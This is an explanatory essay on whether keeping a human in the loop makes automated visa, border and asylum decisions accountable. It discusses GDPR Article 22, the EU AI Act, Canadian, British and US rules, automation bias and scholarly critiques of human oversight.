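# The Human in the Loop as a Guarantee of Accountability in Automated Border and Asylum Decisions

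## The claim that a human in the loop keeps automated decisions accountable

A human in the loop is a person who must review or approve a computer system's output before it takes effect. Immigration authorities in several countries now use software to sort visa applications, check travellers against databases and summarise asylum interviews. When critics object, the authorities commonly reply that a human is in the loop. In October 2026 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, told the magazine WIRED that "trained caseworkers" make its asylum decisions and that its AI tools only assist them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

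Other authorities have said much the same. Chatham House, a London research institute, reported in 2022 that Australian officials had promised that a human would make the final decision even where AI informs it. British officials had given evidence that data-based risk profiling in immigration kept a human in the loop. The British government also uses IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases), a tool that suggests actions in immigration cases, including enforcement against adults and children. The government insists that an official reviews each recommendation, according to Eastern Eye's *AI tool used by Home Office for immigration decisions raises concerns* (2024).

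Taken literally, these statements are about who makes the decision. They reassure listeners, who infer that somebody remains accountable for it. Whether that inference is correct depends on what the person in the loop knows and can do, and on whether anyone questions the decision afterwards.

A requirement for a "human in the loop" can be weaker than it sounds. In the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the principle means that caseworkers cannot use a tool by itself to make a decision. This rules out decisions by software alone, but it does not require anyone to check the software's output. That check depends on a separate rule. The minister Alex Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026).

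### What counts as automated decision-making

Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2024), in *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders*, use the term "automated decision-making" when computers make decisions about people, fully or partly. When an airport e-gate checks a passport and opens, the decision is fully automated. When a computer flags a traveller as suspicious and an officer relies partly on the flag to decide whether to let her through, the decision is partly automated. In this broad sense, the term covers the use of software for any step towards a decision, from sorting files to issuing the result.

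The wide definition matters because most of the disputed systems are only partly automated. In Verfassungsblog's *Introduction to the Symposium on Algorithmic Fairness for Asylum Seekers and Refugees* (2025), Cathryn Costello and Mirko Duković introduce a research project on asylum technology and describe the automation they found as mostly partial. The wide definition also explains how a minister and his critics can both be right about the same tool. In June 2026 Norris told Parliament, in another answer on Parallel Parliament, that AI does not make asylum decisions but provides information that "can further inform choices". Software that does this falls within the wide definition even though a caseworker makes the decision.

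A human *on* the loop monitors a system that acts without waiting for approval, and intervenes when something goes wrong. For example, an officer may supervise a row of e-gates and check a traveller by hand when face recognition fails, while most travellers pass without her making any decision. The official claim is about the human *in* the loop, who has to act in every case before anything happens. Governments have legal as well as political reasons to keep a human in the loop, because European and British data protection law attaches special safeguards to significant decisions made by software without meaningful human involvement.

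The systems at issue fall roughly into these kinds:

- Triage sorts cases into groups that receive different amounts or kinds of scrutiny. IPIC does this for British immigration cases.
- Database and biometric matching compares a name, face or fingerprint with stored records. A match, or hit, sends the case to an official.
- Risk scoring estimates how likely a person is to break the rules. The Dutch foreign ministry has scored short-stay visa applicants on variables such as nationality, gender and age, as Yang and colleagues describe.
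- Machine-made evidence includes estimates of an asylum seeker's age and the results of phone searches, both of which Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, lists among British trials and deployments.
- Text summaries condense interviews or country information. British asylum caseworkers have all had an interview summary tool since April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by a British digital rights organisation.

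A single application can pass through several of these before an official opens it.

### Accountability as a relationship

Politicians use "accountable" loosely to mean open, fair or well run. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower one, which researchers on algorithms have since adopted. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

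The actor can be an official or an agency. The forum can be a superior, a minister, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. In immigration, a caseworker may answer to her team leader while her ministry answers to a tribunal for the same refusal.

Scholars disagree about whether sanctions belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes the possibility of sanctions, because without it an actor merely provides information. But he prefers the word "consequences", because "sanctions" would exclude bodies such as ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. A forum's power to block or amend a decision also counts as a consequence, and it is probably the one that matters most to a refused applicant. A tribunal that overturns the refusal has held the ministry to account, even if nobody disciplines the caseworker.

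Openness alone does not meet this standard. A ministry that publishes its algorithm gives potential forums information they can use, but it owes no explanation to anyone in particular. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports that scholars who apply Bovens's model to algorithms make the same argument, that transparency and explanation are necessary but not sufficient. Records alone are not enough either. *Accountability Capture* (2025), a study of record-keeping about AI, treats records as supporting accountability where they help someone give an account to a forum. A log of every approval a caseworker clicked is of little use if no outside body can demand to see it.

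Bovens's account also separates accountability from prior control, which the official claim runs together. Accountability in his sense requires an actor to explain herself after the fact. A human in the loop acts beforehand, so her approval is a control on the decision, and it contributes to accountability by supplying an actor whom a forum can question later. An agency can also fill that role, so a ministry could in principle answer to a court for a refusal that software issued with no official involved. The official claim is therefore best read to mean that a person's involvement is enough to keep the decision accountable, not that it is necessary.

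Accountability also depends on who can start the process. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public to Bovens's pair of actor and forum, with courts often arbitrating when people contest a harm. Visa applicants fit poorly into any such scheme because they usually live abroad and cannot vote in the country that refuses them. Their ability to contest a refusal therefore depends largely on whether they can reach a court or an ombudsman.

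### The claim as an argument with five conditions

Put together, the claim is that a decision stays accountable because a person makes it. For that to be true, five things have to hold:

1. The case reaches a person.
2. That person has the relevant information.
3. She judges the case independently.
4. She can change the outcome.
5. She, or the institution she works for, must answer to someone for the decision.

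The middle three resemble the factors that Chatham House says effective human control depends on. These include what information the official has from sources other than AI, whether she can form a view independently of the AI analysis, and whether she has both the legal and actual authority to reject that analysis. Chatham House also includes professional knowledge, which affects whether she can make sense of the information and has the confidence to disagree.

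An invented case shows why each condition matters. Esi Boateng, a nurse in Kumasi, applies for a visa to attend her brother's wedding in Europe. Software matches her to a woman in a database who overstayed a visa in 2019, and recommends refusal. The match is false, because the other woman has the same name but a different date of birth. If everything works as governments promise, a caseworker opens the file, notices the two dates, rejects the match and grants the visa. If the caseworker refuses the visa anyway, a tribunal can ask the ministry why and overturn the refusal.

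Suppose the software issues the refusal without any official opening the file, and prints a manager's name under the letter. The manager can describe the system to the tribunal but cannot explain why he refused Boateng, because he never considered her case. If a caseworker does open the file, but her screen shows only the words "adverse immigration history" and not the record behind them, she can defend her refusal sincerely, but her defence is worthless because she never saw the fact that mattered.

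Review can also fail when the caseworker can see both dates. A caseworker who trusts the matching software, or who has forty files to finish by evening, may approve the refusal without comparing them. She will then repeat the recommendation in her written reasons, and a tribunal that questions her will learn nothing more. A more careful colleague might spot the mismatch but find that only a supervisor can clear a hit, and that the supervisor never does. If the tribunal questioned this colleague, it could discover that she had agreed with the applicant all along.

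Finally, a human decision can go unaccounted for even when the caseworker has the full record, the time to read it and the power to grant the visa. If she refuses out of carelessness, no one will ever ask her to explain why when the letter gives no reasons, the applicant cannot appeal and nobody audits refusals.

In several of these versions, there might still be another way to hold someone accountable. A court could hold the ministry responsible for a bad database, or for a screen that hides the record. But the ministry would have to explain these faults with or without a caseworker in the process, so its responsibility does not support the claim that her presence secures accountability.

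The conditions can also be partly met. An official may see most of a file, or may be free to depart from a recommendation but have to fill in an extra form to do so. One visa office may meet all five conditions while another fails two. Judging how far the conditions are met requires evidence about particular systems and the people who work with them, and a general statement that "a human decides" does not provide it.

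### Why people want a human there at all

The most practical reason to keep a human in the loop is that software makes mistakes and a person may catch them. The EU's Court of Justice used this reasoning in 2017, when it examined a plan to send airline passengers' data to Canada for automated screening. According to Chatham House, the court wanted someone to re-examine each positive result individually, by non-automated means, before the authorities acted against the passenger, because the screening could err. But a reviewer helps only if she removes more errors than she adds, and the record of officials deciding without software gives reason for doubt. Costello and Duković point to large studies of asylum decisions in the United States, France and elsewhere that showed a high degree of arbitrariness and discrimination.

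A human official can also treat applicants as individuals. A risk score is based on the records of people who resemble the applicant, whereas an official can take account of a circumstance that no variable captures. The case for individual treatment is probably strongest in asylum, because the decision depends on what would happen to one particular person if a state sent her back. Hertz, Byrne and Gammeltoft-Hansen, as summarised by Costello and Duković, oppose wholesale automation of asylum because the field lacks "ground truth", a stock of known correct answers against which to train or test a system. The same lack also makes it hard to show that a human decision was right.

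Concerns about dignity do not depend on whether a system makes mistakes. In Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* (2025), Caterina Rodelli of the digital rights group Access Now objected to machine-made synopses of asylum interviews as highly dehumanising, and her objection could apply even to a synopsis with no errors. Someone who has described her own persecution may reasonably expect another person to listen. This is more an argument for having a person hear the applicant than for having a person sign the decision. A caseworker who approves a refusal without reading the interview has not heard the applicant's account.

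People also want someone to hold responsible. Laura Smith of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a British charity, told Context that the government should invest in "well-trained, accountable decision-makers" instead of handing such decisions to machines. A supervisor or a tribunal can ask a named official for her reasons, and an official who expects the question may take more care. Governments rely on this idea when they say that a human decides. Critics like Smith accept it too, but they and the governments disagree about whether an official who works with these tools is still accountable in this way.

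Critics argue that software, rules, targets and institutions form a sociotechnical system that shapes the judgment of the person meant to check it. For this reason, *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's AI register, analyses human discretion, bureaucratic process and algorithms as a single system. If the critics are right, a human signature alone does not make a decision accountable. Open Rights Group has made this objection to the British asylum tools.

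## How the law makes safeguards depend on human involvement

The legal rules that apply to a decision often depend on whether an official took part in it. Under European data protection law, people refused by software alone have special protections, which no longer apply once an official has genuinely considered the case. Canada requires a human to make the decision when the stakes are high. In the United States, federal agencies must take extra precautions with an AI tool if its output is a main reason for what officials do. Each of these rules gives governments a reason to overstate the official's role.

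### The 1995 Directive and the fear of deference

The European rule goes back to Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covered decisions that affected them legally or in some other significant way, if the processing evaluated personal aspects such as their creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces the idea to a French law of 1978 and identifies two main fears behind the EU's version. The European Commission worried that people would lose their influence over decisions that institutions based on a "data shadow" alone. It also worried that software's output would look so objective that a human decision-maker would give it too much weight, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities".

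The Commission's second worry was what researchers now call automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite contrary evidence. Article 15 was an odd remedy because it covered only fully automated decisions, which involve no person who could defer to the system.

Bygrave narrowed this gap by reading "solely" loosely. He counted a decision as solely automated if nobody actively exercises real influence on its outcome, even if it is formally attributed to a person. A computer's refusal therefore remains solely automated when an official signs it without assessing it. On a very strict reading, hardly any decision would qualify, since people write the programs.

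The right was also weak because member states could leave it to each person to object, and an organisation that received an objection had to review its criteria critically but did not have to change them. Bygrave expected the article to matter less in government than in business, because administrative law in many countries already offered broad rights of appeal against public bodies. In immigration, that reasoning holds only for applicants who can appeal.

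### Article 22 of the GDPR

*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), replaced the Directive and keeps its basic rule in Article 22. Palmiotto (2024) explains in *When Is a Decision Automated?* that European data protection authorities treat this rule as a general ban, which applies whether or not the affected person objects. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or a law authorises the decision. An immigration authority will normally need such a law.

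Article 22 applies to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are solely automated. According to guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, refusing someone entry to a country and denying them citizenship both have such effects. A decision that meets both conditions is unlawful unless an exception applies.

When a decision relies on the exception for contracts or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must lay down "suitable measures" to protect the person, but Article 22 does not list them, so immigration legislators have more discretion over safeguards than a bank does. Article 22 also limits the use of sensitive data, such as religion or ethnic origin, in all three kinds of decision. Other articles of the GDPR entitle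 the person to know that an automated decision is involved and to receive meaningful information about its logic and likely consequences.

Once a human counts as involved, the ban, the safeguards and these special information rights no longer apply, though the GDPR's general rules still do. In the earlier example, software confuses Esi Boateng, the invented visa applicant, with another woman. If nobody opens Boateng's file before the refusal goes out, she is entitled to learn that software decided her case and something about how it did so. If a caseworker weighs the false match against her other documents and refuses her, these articles give her no such right, even though the same mistake may have led to the refusal.

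Different rules apply when authorities process data for law enforcement. Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive also prohibits solely automated decisions, but it covers legal effects only when they are adverse. Only a law can authorise an exception, and it must provide at least a right to human intervention. The article does not mention a right to contest the decision. Palmiotto adds that the Directive's transparency standards are lower than the GDPR's. Border systems often look for security threats and immigration risks at the same time, so a traveller may find it hard to tell which set of rules protects her.

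### How much involvement is enough

The authorities' guidelines require human involvement to be "meaningful" rather than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. National regulators and courts have built on this. According to Palmiotto, they look at staff training, reporting lines, chains of approval and internal policies before deciding whether a reviewer had real discretion.

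These criteria roughly match three of the conditions behind the official claim: that the decision-maker has the relevant information, judges independently and can change the outcome. They do not require her to answer to anyone afterwards. A careful caseworker whose refusals nobody can challenge would meet the criteria, and her involvement would also remove the applicant's right under Article 22 to contest the decision.

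The EU's Court of Justice gave its first major judgment on Article 22 in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A bank had denied someone credit on the basis of a score calculated by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender decides whether to grant the loan. An organisation therefore cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having a person make the final decision after the score is produced.

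The same reasoning could apply to visas. If caseworkers at a consulate almost always refuse the applicants whom software rates as high-risk, the rating is arguably the decision. Palmiotto welcomes the judgment but expects it to be harder to use outside banking. She argues that SCHUFA was a clear case because evidence showed that the bank had no real discretion. An immigration ministry can usually point to a manual that tells caseworkers to consider the whole file. To show that caseworkers do not do so, an applicant would probably need figures on how often they depart from the rating, which the ministry holds. The judgment also does not bind British courts, because the Court gave it after Britain left the EU.

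### The migration systems that Article 22 misses

Palmiotto tested the legal categories against a 2023 survey of migration technology in Europe by Derya Ozkul, a researcher on the same project, and found that the only solely automated decisions in this field were positive ones. The EU designed ETIAS, its travel authorisation system for visitors who do not need a visa, to issue an authorisation automatically when its checks produce no hit and to refer the application to an official in a member state when they do. Norway similarly automates approvals of some family immigration and citizenship applications and leaves the rest to caseworkers.

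Article 22 therefore mainly protects people whose requests were granted, though whether it covers even them is debatable. Palmiotto thinks it does, because the Law Enforcement Directive uses the word "adverse" and the GDPR does not. Bygrave, writing about the 1995 Data Protection Directive, thought it extremely doubtful that the right covered purely beneficial decisions.

Palmiotto proposes three categories for the remaining systems, based on what officials do with the output. She uses "triage" only for sorting that directs work within the agency, and "suspicion" for sorting that flags people for investigation.

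| Category | Example | Why Article 22 does not normally apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated triage | Software assigned applications to the British settlement scheme for EU citizens to caseworkers according to their skills and experience | The system only allocates the case, and the caseworker decides it |
| Automated suspicion | A British tool flags couples whose marriage may be a sham | An official chooses whether to investigate and what to do next |
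| Automated evidence | A German tool estimates from a recording which dialect an asylum seeker speaks | An official weighs the estimate with other material |

She argues that each of these can harm people before anyone makes a final decision. Officials investigating suspected sham marriages interrupted weddings to ask couples about their sex lives. When campaigners challenged a British tool that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". That may have been accurate, but it did not answer the complaint that applicants of some nationalities faced more scrutiny than others.

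Palmiotto would fill the gap with ordinary public law. Suspicion should be reasonable and specific to the individual, whether it comes from an officer or a program, as the EU's Court of Justice has required for the screening of airline passengers. Applicants should be able to see and challenge evidence, including evidence that a program supplies. The main attraction of her approach is that these rights do not depend on how much a human contributed. As she accepts, suspicion and evidence overlap, since a risk score that prompts a marriage investigation can later be kept in the couple's residence file as evidence. Applicants can also use these rights only if they find out that a program produced the suspicion or the evidence.

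### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly avoids the word "solely". It regulates AI as a product and places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including many that only assist an official. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which in migration, asylum and border control include assessing the risks that people pose and helping authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits.

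Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that a person can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the result. These requirements concern what the system makes possible, so a developer can meet them with a clear screen and a working override button even if the caseworker has too little time to use either.

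The Act also gives people a right that applies even when a human is involved in the decision. Anyone significantly and adversely affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. Palmiotto calls this a cornerstone right, which the European Parliament added during the negotiations. Boateng could rely on it whether the refusal came from a caseworker or a computer, provided the matching software counted as high-risk.

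Under Article 6(3), a system listed in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exception is meant for tools that perform a narrow procedural task, prepare for an assessment or improve work that a person has already completed. Developers judge whether their own products qualify. Palmiotto finds the exception worrying because it implies that a tool can affect fundamental rights only if it has a prominent role in the decision.

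The exception never applies to systems that profile people, that is, use personal data to evaluate their characteristics or likely behaviour. A visa risk score is profiling, so it stays high-risk even if the caseworker is free to depart from it. A tool that summarises interviews is harder to classify. Its developer could argue that it only prepares material for an official and evaluates nobody, while an asylum seeker could reply that what it leaves out may influence the outcome. Systems that only distribute files among caseworkers are not listed in Annex III. The Commission has defended treating them as low-risk by arguing that an official who receives an unsuitable case can pass it on.

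The Act's most concrete requirement for human reviewers is in Article 14(5), which prohibits acting on a biometric identification by a high-risk system until at least two people have verified it. The final text allows an exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law. The strictest form of human review can therefore be waived in border and asylum cases, where a false match can lead to detention or removal.

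The Act originally scheduled the duties for Annex III systems to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the digital omnibus, that would postpone these duties until December 2027 at the latest.

### Canada and Britain

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal agencies. As it stood in 2021, it required specific points of human intervention in decisions likely to have a high or very high impact, and added that "the final decision must be made by a human". An agency covered by this rule cannot avoid its obligations by adding an official, because the rule already requires one. But the requirement concerns who makes the decision, so an official who approves a recommendation without reading it could satisfy its wording.

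Britain kept *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) as domestic law after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22. At the end of January 2026, ministers could make regulations under the new Articles 22A to 22D, but the other provisions were not yet in force. Eduverse's reference page *Automated individual decision-making* now describes the old article as repealed in Britain.

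The new statutory text defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone who applies this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. This makes it harder for a ministry to argue that any human contact with the file is enough. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, had already said in its 2020 guidance that a decision does not fall outside Article 22 just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it.

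In other respects the new rules are looser. The old article banned significant, solely automated decisions unless an exception applied. The new ones mostly permit such decisions if the organisation informs the person, lets her make representations, and enables her to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, and these will matter a good deal in asylum because a claim of persecution usually concerns the applicant's religion, politics, ethnicity or sexuality. A visitor visa refusal based on income and travel history might not involve such data.

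Ministers also gain the power to make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, specifying that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A government could use this power to specify that hurried approvals don't count, or that minimal review is enough. In immigration, the government would be writing the definition for decisions made by its own department.

### The American "principal basis" test

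*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Executive Office of the President known as M-25-21, sets rules for how American federal agencies use AI. It classes AI as "high-impact" when its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency must test a high-impact tool before using it, assess and monitor its effects, train its operators, arrange human oversight, and offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

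The memorandum presumes some uses to be high-impact, including risk assessments of foreign nationals in immigration, asylum, detention and travel approval. Officials can rebut the presumption in writing. They can argue that the deciding official relied mainly on something other than the system's output. Pointing to a person in the process is not enough, because the memorandum allows a high-impact finding "whether there is or is not human oversight".

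The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs American border control and immigration enforcement, has used this argument often. Its January 2026 inventory listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and 108 as not, and DHS rebutted the presumption for another 46, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Many of those 46 belong to the border agency and to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). One is ELITE, which helps ICE officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that ELITE produces only standardised address data, and that this data is not a principal basis for any decision with significant effects.

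Whether an AI system is classed as high-impact can depend on which decision one considers, as surveillance towers on the border show. The towers detect movement, assess whether it is likely to be a person and alert border agents. DHS did not class them as high-impact because the AI only signals that something it has learned to recognise is there, according to the inventory entry quoted in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026). Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, objects that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

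She is persuasive about the dispatch of officers, but an arrest is different because the agent can see the person by then and has their own reasons for making it. The dispute is about whether sending officers towards someone already significantly affects that person's rights. If it does, the towers fit the definition, whatever the agent later decides.

The argument predates the current memorandum. Guidance under President Biden also used the phrase "a principal basis", and Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* describes how DHS applied it in its December 2024 inventory. DHS decided that a border system that tells people from animals and vehicles did not affect rights, because an agent reviewed the output before making a decision. Just Security points out that "a" principal basis need not be the main one, so an important factor should be enough, but DHS has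 in practice required more.

According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), when DHS moved a border agency tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity out of the high-impact class in July 2026, it gave no reason and deleted the risk information it had previously published. The department did explain why it downgraded a visa database with face recognition, describing it as an advanced search function.

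The high-impact label has not guaranteed the safeguards either. DHS accepted that Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app for immigration agents, was high-impact, but in January 2026 agents were already using it although ICE had not finished an impact assessment or set up an appeal process. Agencies had until 3 April to meet the requirements or stop using such tools. DHS did not publish its update, which filled in most of the missing sections, until July.

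### Whether "meaningful" involvement is a real test

Green (2022) makes the broadest critique of such rules in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend such oversight. Of these, 23 were passed or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. He grouped them by their central principle for human oversight.

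In one researcher's collection, twenty documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen, including Canada's Directive, stress that a human must keep discretion over the outcome, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". These counts represent his collection better than the world's laws, because he found the documents through searches and literature, and because ten of the fourteen that stress discretion concern the American risk tools and none of those ten is about immigration.

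Green alleges two flaws in these policies. The first is that they rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which, in his reading of the research, people do badly. The second follows from the first. If oversight does not work, a rule that permits an algorithm on condition of oversight makes a faulty tool seem legitimate and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame for its errors to the official at the end of the process. He would require agencies to justify a tool before they adopt it.

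The second flaw depends on the first, because if officials did catch most errors, a rule that relied on them would give real protection, and the legitimacy it lent would be deserved. Green's charge that the rules are easy to evade does not depend on what people are able to do. He argues that, at least by the letter of the law, any nominal human involvement avoids the restrictions on "solely" automated decisions, which gives agencies an incentive to add some. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Humanwashing* that legal exemptions for systems with a human role reward the label "human in the loop" without requiring anyone to explain what the human does.

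A defender of the GDPR has a good answer to the charge that the law accepts any human at all, which is that rubber-stamping has never been enough. Bygrave read the 1995 rule that way, the authorities' guidelines reject token gestures, the ICO agrees, and the new British statute makes meaningful involvement the test. Green responds that none of the documents in his collection defines "meaningful" precisely. He draws three elements from them: the reviewer can override the system, understands how it works, and considers all the relevant information without depending on the system. He argues that the power to override already exists in most high-stakes settings and has not improved decisions.

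The defence also depends on someone applying the test. Regulators and courts have done so in some fields, and SCHUFA shows that a court will look behind a formal human decision. But Palmiotto's examples come from credit scoring, public administration and especially the gig economy. She gives no example of a regulator or court finding that a visa or asylum office's human review was token. This could be because these offices review cases properly, or equally because hardly anyone has been in a position to complain.

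To show that a caseworker's review was only a formality, an applicant has to know that software was involved and how the caseworker used it. The GDPR's special right to that information applies only if the decision was solely automated, which is what the applicant is trying to prove. The Home Office began using its visa sorting tool in 2015, but the public did not know about it until campaigners challenged it in 2020. People refused visas in those years had little reason to ask whether a human had really decided.

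## The argument that human judgment is shaped by the system it oversees

The legal tests of "meaningful" involvement assume that an official with enough authority, competence and information can form her own view of the case. Some anthropologists, geographers and lawyers doubt this. They argue that the categories on her screen, her training, her targets and her employer's suspicion of applicants have already helped to form her judgment, so she is not checking the system from outside. If so, an office could pass every legal test and still fail the condition that its officials judge independently.

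The critique comes in three strengths, and evidence for a weaker version does not establish a stronger one:

- Influence: the system affects what the official decides.
- Fusion: the official and the system form one decision-maker, so it makes no sense to ask which of them decided.
- No outside: nobody's judgment is independent of the system.

### How a system influences the people who use it

One source of the critique is the work of Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in California. *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), her study of how people and machines communicate, argues that what people do depends essentially on their circumstances, and that plans are rough guides they consult along the way. She called this view "situated action". It opposed the idea, held by cognitive scientists of the time, that plans produce people's actions. Suchman compared a plan to a map,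 which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see it for herself.

The British rule that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding is a plan in this sense. To find out what the rule achieves, someone would have to watch caseworkers work through a queue of files with a tool's output already on the screen.

Suchman also argued that people mostly deliberate when something goes wrong, and that they hardly notice how they work while it runs smoothly. On this account, even a very conscientious caseworker is unlikely to stop and think about a false match that looks exactly like a true one, because nothing appears to have gone wrong.

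Suchman's account of explanations is more awkward for accountability. People can always describe their actions as if they had followed a rational plan, but they construct the description afterwards. When a tribunal asks a caseworker why she refused a visa, her answer may be sincere and orderly but still a poor record of what led her to refuse.

In an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, which Suchman retells, students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and he answered at random. The students found coherent advice in the answers. When two answers clashed, they decided that the counsellor had changed his mind or had some deeper purpose. A caseworker who sees an unexplained warning on a file could similarly find a suspicious detail that seems to account for it. But the students believed that a person was advising them, and nobody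 had asked them to look for mistakes, so the experiment does not show how often trained reviewers rationalise arbitrary answers.

If an official's actions depend on circumstances, the software does not determine them, and a caseworker who happens to notice a wrong date can still act on it.

A system's categories may influence the reviewing official less noticeably. In *The Human in the Feedback Loop* (2024), the Australian legal scholar Niamh Kinchin examined research projects that use machine learning to predict the outcome of asylum cases. The "human" in her title is the refugee, not the official who reviews the system. She found that none of the projects explicitly based its model's features on the legal definition of a refugee. One Danish project included whether the applicant had first sought asylum in another country, which is not a ground for refusal under the 1951 Refugee Convention,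 the treaty that defines who is a refugee.

Kinchin sees no problem with using such a model to look for bias in past decisions. She worries that agencies will turn similar models into tools that recommend outcomes, and that the chosen features will begin to stand in for the law. An official who took the recommendation seriously would then give weight to something the law ignores, probably without knowing it. If the agency later trained the tool on her decisions, the next version would learn the same mistake. This is more a warning than a finding, because Kinchin reports that prediction in asylum remains largely experimental.

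She does not conclude that human review is useless. Tse (2025), in *The ‘life-changing’ risks of AI replacing human reasoning*, quotes her as saying that a human decision-maker "must always retain final control". But her own argument makes the value of that control harder to judge, because officials can make the final decision while still asking the questions they learned to ask by using the tool.

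Researchers can test fairly easily whether a single tool influences officials. They can give officials the same files, attach different recommendations at random and compare the decisions. If the recommendation makes no difference, the thesis is false for that tool. Some influence is intended, since a ministry buys software so that officials will take notice of it. It becomes a fault when officials also follow recommendations that are wrong, which the experiments on automation bias examine. Slower influences are harder to isolate, because something like an office's suspicion of applicants affects everyone who works there, whichever recommendation they see. To study these, researchers would have to compare offices or follow officials who move between them.

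### Whether official and system form one decision-maker

Louise Amoore, a political geographer at Durham University in England, argues that human and algorithmic judgment are fused. *Cloud Ethics* (Amoore, 2020) treats both human and algorithmic decisions as opaque and based on partial knowledge. In a public conversation about the book (UNSW Centre for Ideas, *Cloud Ethics*), she called the appeal to a human in the loop understandable but thought it limited the questions people ask. She wanted to know which humans they had in mind, since "the human" has often meant a small group of white men with the power to control outcomes.

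She also described how working with algorithms changes people. Surgeons learning to operate with robots told her what "we" did in the operating theatre, and when she asked whether they meant the team, they said they meant the robot too. She said border guards come to understand their own position differently when they work with risk scores.

In *Louise Amoore, Cloud Ethics*, a review of the book, Jeffery (2021) explains Amoore's view that because surgeon and robot act together, neither can be accountable alone, and ethics has to deal with a "composite form of being". In *On Intuition*, Amoore extends this to the courts, arguing that they keep looking for a particular surgeon or drone pilot who made the error while machine learning is changing what it means to be human.

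The surgeons' "we" is weak evidence for so large a claim, since a driver may say "we broke down" about herself and her car. Suchman uses the cover of her 2007 book *Human–Machine Reconfigurations*, which shows a medieval design for a hand-washing machine with a bird and a small human figure, to make a more cautious point. She likes the picture because it is difficult to tell who is doing what in the service of whom. But contributions that are hard to tell apart can still be separate.

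Researchers could get better evidence by having many officials each use several tools. If each official's rate of catching errors stays about the same across tools, researchers can separate her contribution from the software's, and fusion is a poor description. If the results depend on the pairing, so that an official who is careful with one tool is careless with another, assessing either the official or the tool alone would be misleading.

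Even then, someone could still be accountable, since a court can hold the ministry responsible. Amoore told UNSW Centre for Ideas that her view should extend the points at which people can think about human responsibility, rather than reduce it. In one of her examples, police use face recognition on a crowd of protesters, and the software outputs a number such as 0.67. Before any officer looked at a screen, somebody had to decide how high the number must be for a person to become a target. If fusion is true, it undermines the claim that the official at the end of the process secures accountability, but it gives a court or parliament more reason to question the people who bought and set up the system.

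### Whether any judgment lies outside the system

Readers of *Cloud Ethics* disagree about whether Amoore leaves room for any position outside the algorithm. Jeffery writes that algorithms both make decisions and supply the framework in which people make them, so that "there ceases to be an outside to the algorithm". In Dwyer and O'Grady's review forum *Cloud Ethics*, the geographer Till Straube finds that the book leaves room for outside positions from which people can make political claims about the algorithm.

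Amoore's remarks about past decisions give the no-outside thesis some concrete support. She says a risk-scoring system contains the results of thousands of earlier human decisions, so one person's successful visa application may be connected to a stranger's refusal years later. This matters for human review because the official and the software may have learned from the same source.

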